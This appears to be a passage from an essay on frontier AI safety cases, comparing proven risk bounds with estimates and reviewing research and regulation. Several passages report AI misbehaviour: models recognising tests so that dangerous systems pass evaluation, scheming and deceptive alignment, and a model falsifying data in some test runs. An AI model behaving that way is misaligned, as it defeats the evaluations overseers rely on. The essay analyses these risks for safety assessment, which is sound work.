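A bound of one in a billion that depends on a false assumption looks just like one that doesn't, and a wrong estimate looks just like a right one. Loose bounds are easier to spot. A bound of 100% is obviously empty, and comparing a 5% bound with the requirement shows that it is too loose.

Formal proofs do help reviewers decide where to look for bugs. In the three verified systems, the faulty parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs assumed to be correct. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The proofs' assumptions about the network were precise enough to test, whereas the assumption that a model behaves the same in tests as in use is much harder to check.

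Estimates have a different advantage in that events can contradict them. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether the method behind a risk estimate also predicts the right number of smaller, more common accidents. Feynman similarly argued that if the Shuttle's risk was much higher than one in 100,000, there should have been near misses, and there were. Near misses can't reveal a problem with an empty bound, because it is compatible with any number of them.

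Tests of AI systems may show fewer near misses than real use would, but they can still be informative. In 2026, incidents during cybersecurity evaluations made Anthropic less certain about the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, so it raised its assessment of that risk from "very low" to "low".

### When a wrong number is worse than an empty bound

Suppose 1,000 AI systems need approval, 950 of them safe and 50 dangerous, and nobody can prove an informative bound for any of them. An estimation method rejects 90% of the dangerous systems, but also 10% of the safe ones.

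| What the regulator does | Safe systems approved | Dangerous systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses any system without an informative bound | 0 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 950 | 50 |
| Follows the estimates | 855 | 5 |
| Follows the estimates, but every dangerous system passes by recognising tests | 855 | 50 |

Following good estimates is better than refusing everything if one dangerous system does less harm than 171 safe ones do good. In the last row, though, following the estimates is worse than approving everything, because the regulator rejects 95 safe systems and still approves every dangerous one. The regulator also probably believes that only about five dangerous systems got through.

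The case for insisting on bounds is strongest when a single failure could be catastrophic. The harm could then easily exceed the good done by 171 safe systems, so the regulator should refuse, and an empty bound gives no reason to do otherwise. With an empty bound, the regulator also knows that the question is still open, whereas the figure of one in 100,000 at NASA made it seem settled. This advantage is lost if people don't recognise that the bound is empty, as may happen when someone has labelled the system "certified safe".

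The case for estimates is strongest when rejecting a system is not safe, or when the regulator would approve it anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that if people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with rough, disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. A hospital that rejects a new controller for its water tank still has to run the pump, and the old method may be more dangerous.

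NASA officials had said that they relied on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probabilities for crewed flights, yet their managers put the Shuttle's risk of failure at one in 100,000. A safety officer who counted past rocket launches found 121 failures in nearly 2,900. Feynman used this record to suggest a failure rate of about one in 50 for a mature rocket, or perhaps slightly below one in 100 with special care. Since each Shuttle had two boosters, that implies a booster failure on roughly one flight in 25 to one in 50. This crude estimate was somewhat too high for the programme as a whole, but much closer than the managers' figure. Developers estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe have no comparable record of failures, so their estimates depend much more on the argument behind them.

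## What frontier AI developers' safety arguments rest on

Two proposals from 2024 shaped most later work on how AI developers might argue that their models are safe. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument, which differ in how much of the argument could be a bound or an estimate:

| Argument | Claim | What it could rest on |
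|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause the harm | A statistical bound on its success in test tasks, plus judgement that the tasks are realistic |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the model from causing harm | A bound on how often the safeguards fail, or an estimate |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause harm but won't | Mostly judgement, because a model that recognises tests can pass them |
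| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe | An estimate based on the advisers' record on questions people can check, plus judgement about the rest |

Developers will probably have to move down this list as models become more capable, so the first claim they can no longer rely on will be the one that is easiest to measure.

Even an inability argument needs judgement. Suppose a model fails all 300 hacking tasks in a test. By the rule of three, its success rate on such tasks is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and 500 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would almost certainly produce at least one success. The testers may also have failed to get the model's best performance.

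The other proposal, by Buhl and colleagues, allows any mix of evidence. It also allows numerical targets, such as their limit of 10⁻⁷ per year on the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Supporting that target from the track record alone would take 30 million years without such an event, so nearly all the support would have to come from an argument.

### A cyberattack argument with numbers attached

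In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. They applied Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's strict form of safety case, to a published template for arguing that a model can't give meaningful help with cyberattacks.

The template's top claim is that deploying the model doesn't pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Developers can test the first part of the argument, that the model wouldn't help attackers with known kinds of attack even without safeguards. The second part is that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Nobody can test for attacks that don't exist yet, so this part relies on the developer noticing a new attack and shutting the model down in time.

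Barrett and colleagues filled in the second part with hypothetical details. The developer detects any new kind of attack within one day, updates the safety case within five days and takes the model offline within one more, seven days in total. No new kind of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, so one that uses AI won't either.

That last step would fail if AI made attacks spread faster. The historical record also starts at detection, so it leaves out any earlier damage. Barrett and colleagues don't present the argument as strong, and they point out that it considers only financial harm.

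The seven-day claim has seven components. Three are claims about detecting the attack, updating the case and shutting the model down. Each has a side-claim that the evidence for it is relevant, and a final side-claim is that no delays occur between the steps. Barrett and colleagues assigned these probabilities for illustration:

| Step | Claim is true, given the evidence | Side-claim is true |
|---|---|---|
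| Detect the attack within one day | 60% | 80% |
| Update the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% |
| Take the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% |
| No delays between the steps | – | 80% |

Adding up the doubts gives a lower bound on overall confidence. Here the doubts total 150%, so the bound is zero, which holds for any argument. Multiplying the seven probabilities instead gives an estimate of 17%.

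Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume independence, but only the multiplication needs it. Without it, these numbers allow any overall confidence from 0 to 60%, because the whole argument can't be more probable than its weakest component. They note that the same team might carry out all three steps on the same budget. If so, the steps would tend to succeed or fail together, and 17% would probably be too low.

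Better evidence would bring the two results closer together, but it would have to be very strong. For 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, each of the seven components needs about 99.3% confidence if all are equal. These components are only a fragment of the full case, and with 70 components, each would need about 99.93%.

### Fifty simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method to get less arbitrary probabilities. In this method, experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. In the final average, they gave more weight to instances whose answers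 changed least between rounds.

The simulated experts first answered 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events after the model's training data ended. Their forecasts were better calibrated than those of the website's users, meaning that the probabilities they gave were closer to how often the events happened.

Barrett and colleagues then used the method on eight defeaters, or objections, listed in the template. For seven of them, the estimated probability that the objection was correct was between 62% and 73%, including 71% for cyber risks outpacing the developer's monitoring and 67% for developers having an incentive not to shut a model down. The estimate for the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, was 19%. When they repeated the whole process ten times, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

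They see this consistency as an advantage, because an outside assessor could reproduce the numbers. But a wrong answer can be consistent too. Fifty instances of one model have learned from the same data, so they may share mistakes, whatever roles they play. The Metaculus test is also much too small to validate probabilities like 99.3%. Even if the method had called 100 events nearly certain and all had happened, its error rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing an error rate below 0.7% would take more than 400 such forecasts without a mistake.

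### Why the numbers are hard to defend

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the overall figure for a realistic case could easily fall to zero. Many of the inputs are judgements about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. Data on such questions may not exist, or may not apply once attackers change their methods.

The calculation also penalises thoroughness, because adding another uncertain claim always lowers the result, even if the claim was necessary and a less careful team had left it out. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this with a manual adjustment, but that makes the result more subjective.

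Relying on monitoring also creates a circular problem. The developer uses monitoring because it can't predict new kinds of attack. But monitoring might miss one, so Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the remaining risk. To do that, the developer would have to know how likely and how harmful the unpredictable attacks are.

Practitioners are also sceptical of quantified confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed it negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using the numbers for comparisons.

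The cyberattack example illustrates this more modest use. One defeater is that new attacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks. If disproving it raised confidence in the detection claim from 60% to 85%, overall confidence would rise from 17% to 25%. Another defeater is that executives might ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure. If disproving it raised confidence in the shutdown claim from 80% to 90%, overall confidence would rise only to 20%. So a team with limited time might investigate detection first, even if it trusts none of the absolute figures.

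Barrett and colleagues also suggest putting the probability inside the claim. A developer could argue that the chance of damage above a stated amount is at most some percentage, instead of arguing that there is no unacceptable risk and then attaching a confidence level. This weaker claim may be easier to support. The developer would still need a confidence level for the argument, but a regulator could compare the claim with a requirement.

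### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues found in March 2026 that the vast majority of analyses in research on safety cases for frontier AI were qualitative. They accept qualitative arguments, as safety engineers generally do, but object that the field uses the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method.

Their main complaint is that much of the research focuses on testing whether a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at an engine are only part of the evidence. If an AI developer presents only final tests, it is in effect arguing that it looked for problems and found none.

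This criticism is especially important if models recognise tests. A record showing that the developer removed information about weapons from the training data is still evidence even if the model recognises every test, because the model's behaviour in tests can't distort it. However, the record doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyberattack template that Barrett and colleagues used. The original template links evidence to the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, with no argument connecting the two. The seven-component fragment gives some idea of how much that missing argument would have to cover.

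Another criticism concerns which harms to include. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goal is a hazard only if it might cause damage on that scale, and who should decide. They also point out that the severity of human extinction seems infinite, so if risk is probability times severity, even a negligible probability would be unacceptable.

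They suggest handling this with the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, which weighs each safeguard's cost against its benefit. But if the harm is infinite, any safeguard that makes it less likely is worth any cost. If a developer assigns the harm a finite value, it still needs to estimate how much each safeguard helps.

One case study starts from the goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It considers two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, and a model being able to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with published research as evidence.

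The paper gives a simpler example of this reasoning, about weapons. The training data contains dangerous information and is too large for all of it to be removed. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this doesn't always work, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Whoever is responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept what remains. That person may also have to accept that training on human feedback can make models more inclined to flatter users.

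The example shows who did what and why, which is useful to an auditor. It includes no estimate of how much risk remains after each step, so the person responsible would have to rely on judgement. The larger argument is also incomplete, because controlling two hazards doesn't rule out a catastrophe from a third. Feakins and colleagues offer it as an illustration and say there are many other hazards.

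Some researchers doubt that formal proof will work for large general-purpose networks and instead recommend industry standards similar to the integrity levels used for conventional software. Developers' own safety levels look similar, but they specify which capabilities require extra protection, whereas an integrity level limits how often a function may fail.

### Numbers about tests, judgements about catastrophe

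Developers do publish many numbers. The 2026 results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models include measured rates of misbehaviour as well as overall verdicts, and Feakins and colleagues cite an earlier result from OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. The table sets out what supports four of these claims:

| Claim | Support | What it leaves to judgement |
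|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment can reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1% | Measured rates | Whether under 1% is acceptable |
| GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test | A count, which implies an upper limit of about 0.26% | Whether the model behaves the same way in normal use |
| Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than its predecessor on replayed coding tasks | A measured comparison | Whether the remaining misbehaviour is acceptable |
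| The risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models is "low" | A judgement | How low the risk is |

None of the four safety arguments rests on a proof, and the only one about catastrophe is not quantified. Sound statistics can still provide little evidence about the final claim, as Apollo concluded about its own tests of Astra.

A verdict such as "low" is also hard to check. When Anthropic raised its assessment from "very low", readers learned that the risk had gone up but not whether it had doubled or grown a hundredfold. Nobody could compare either verdict with a numerical target like Buhl and colleagues' 10⁻⁷, and it is unclear what observation would contradict either one. Barrett and colleagues recommend defining an unacceptable risk as, for example, more than a stated probability of losing a stated amount of money or number of lives.

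They also propose giving executives a one-page picture that separately rates the evidence, the argument, the level of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. In their mock-up, the numerical confidence is low, which they think may be realistic for a cyberattack case. A single word for the overall risk would hide that low confidence.

### What official rules ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to calling for a numerical estimate of risk. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that make the most capable models agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk such as help with biological weapons. But these estimates can be qualitative, so a rating like "moderate" is enough. The companies also agree to define levels of risk in advance,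 and can base them on what a model is able to do.

The American commitments are less specific about risk. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement from September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

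| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Bring basic internal standards for the controls into force | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | January 2027 |

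None of these commitments requires a company to estimate how likely a failure is, let alone prove a limit on that likelihood. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That could become a testable specification if someone defined "unexpected". A company could then report how many times its models had broken the rule, and an auditor could calculate an upper limit on the rate of violations.

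As Stan notes, the commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Such auditors have much less power than the inspectors at Sizewell B, who could withhold permission to run the software.

### The dispute over high-assurance cases

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. A high-assurance safety case is a thorough argument, which outsiders can check, that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low. Greenblatt thinks the necessary science probably won't be ready in time. He also doesn't expect companies to stop on their own when they can't make the case, since their competitors would continue.

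Greenblatt prefers risk reports to safety cases. In a risk report, a company estimates the risk and gives its evidence. A company that believes its model carries a 5% risk of catastrophe can say so in a risk report, but it can't honestly argue that the model is safe. If it has to write a safety case anyway, it has a reason to persuade itself that the risk is lower. Feakins and colleagues summarise this as a worry about bad "epistemic effects".

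They reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants. They think the criticism applies to "paper safety", in which people write a document to confirm a decision they have already made. Safety engineers have criticised this practice for years, and the Nimrod's safety case is a notorious example.

Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will be biased and suggest having other people challenge them. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest case for one side. Challengers inside and outside the company would act as prosecutors, looking for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system whose outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. The comparison works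 only if the challengers have access and resources comparable to the developer's, and someone other than the developer can act as the judge.

These replies support writing safety cases, but they don't show that companies can reach high assurance. Barrett and colleagues' arithmetic suggests otherwise. For 99.9% confidence in their small fragment, each of the seven components would need about 99.986% confidence, and they considered even 99.3% extremely difficult. As they suggest, several independent lines of argument for the same claim might help, but someone would have to show that the lines are independent.

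Greenblatt's prediction about what companies will do depends partly on their incentives, which governments can change. British offshore operators write safety cases because regulations require it. A similar law for AI could stop a company from deploying a model without an adequate case. But the law could not supply the missing evidence, so regulators would have to be willing to refuse approval, possibly for years.
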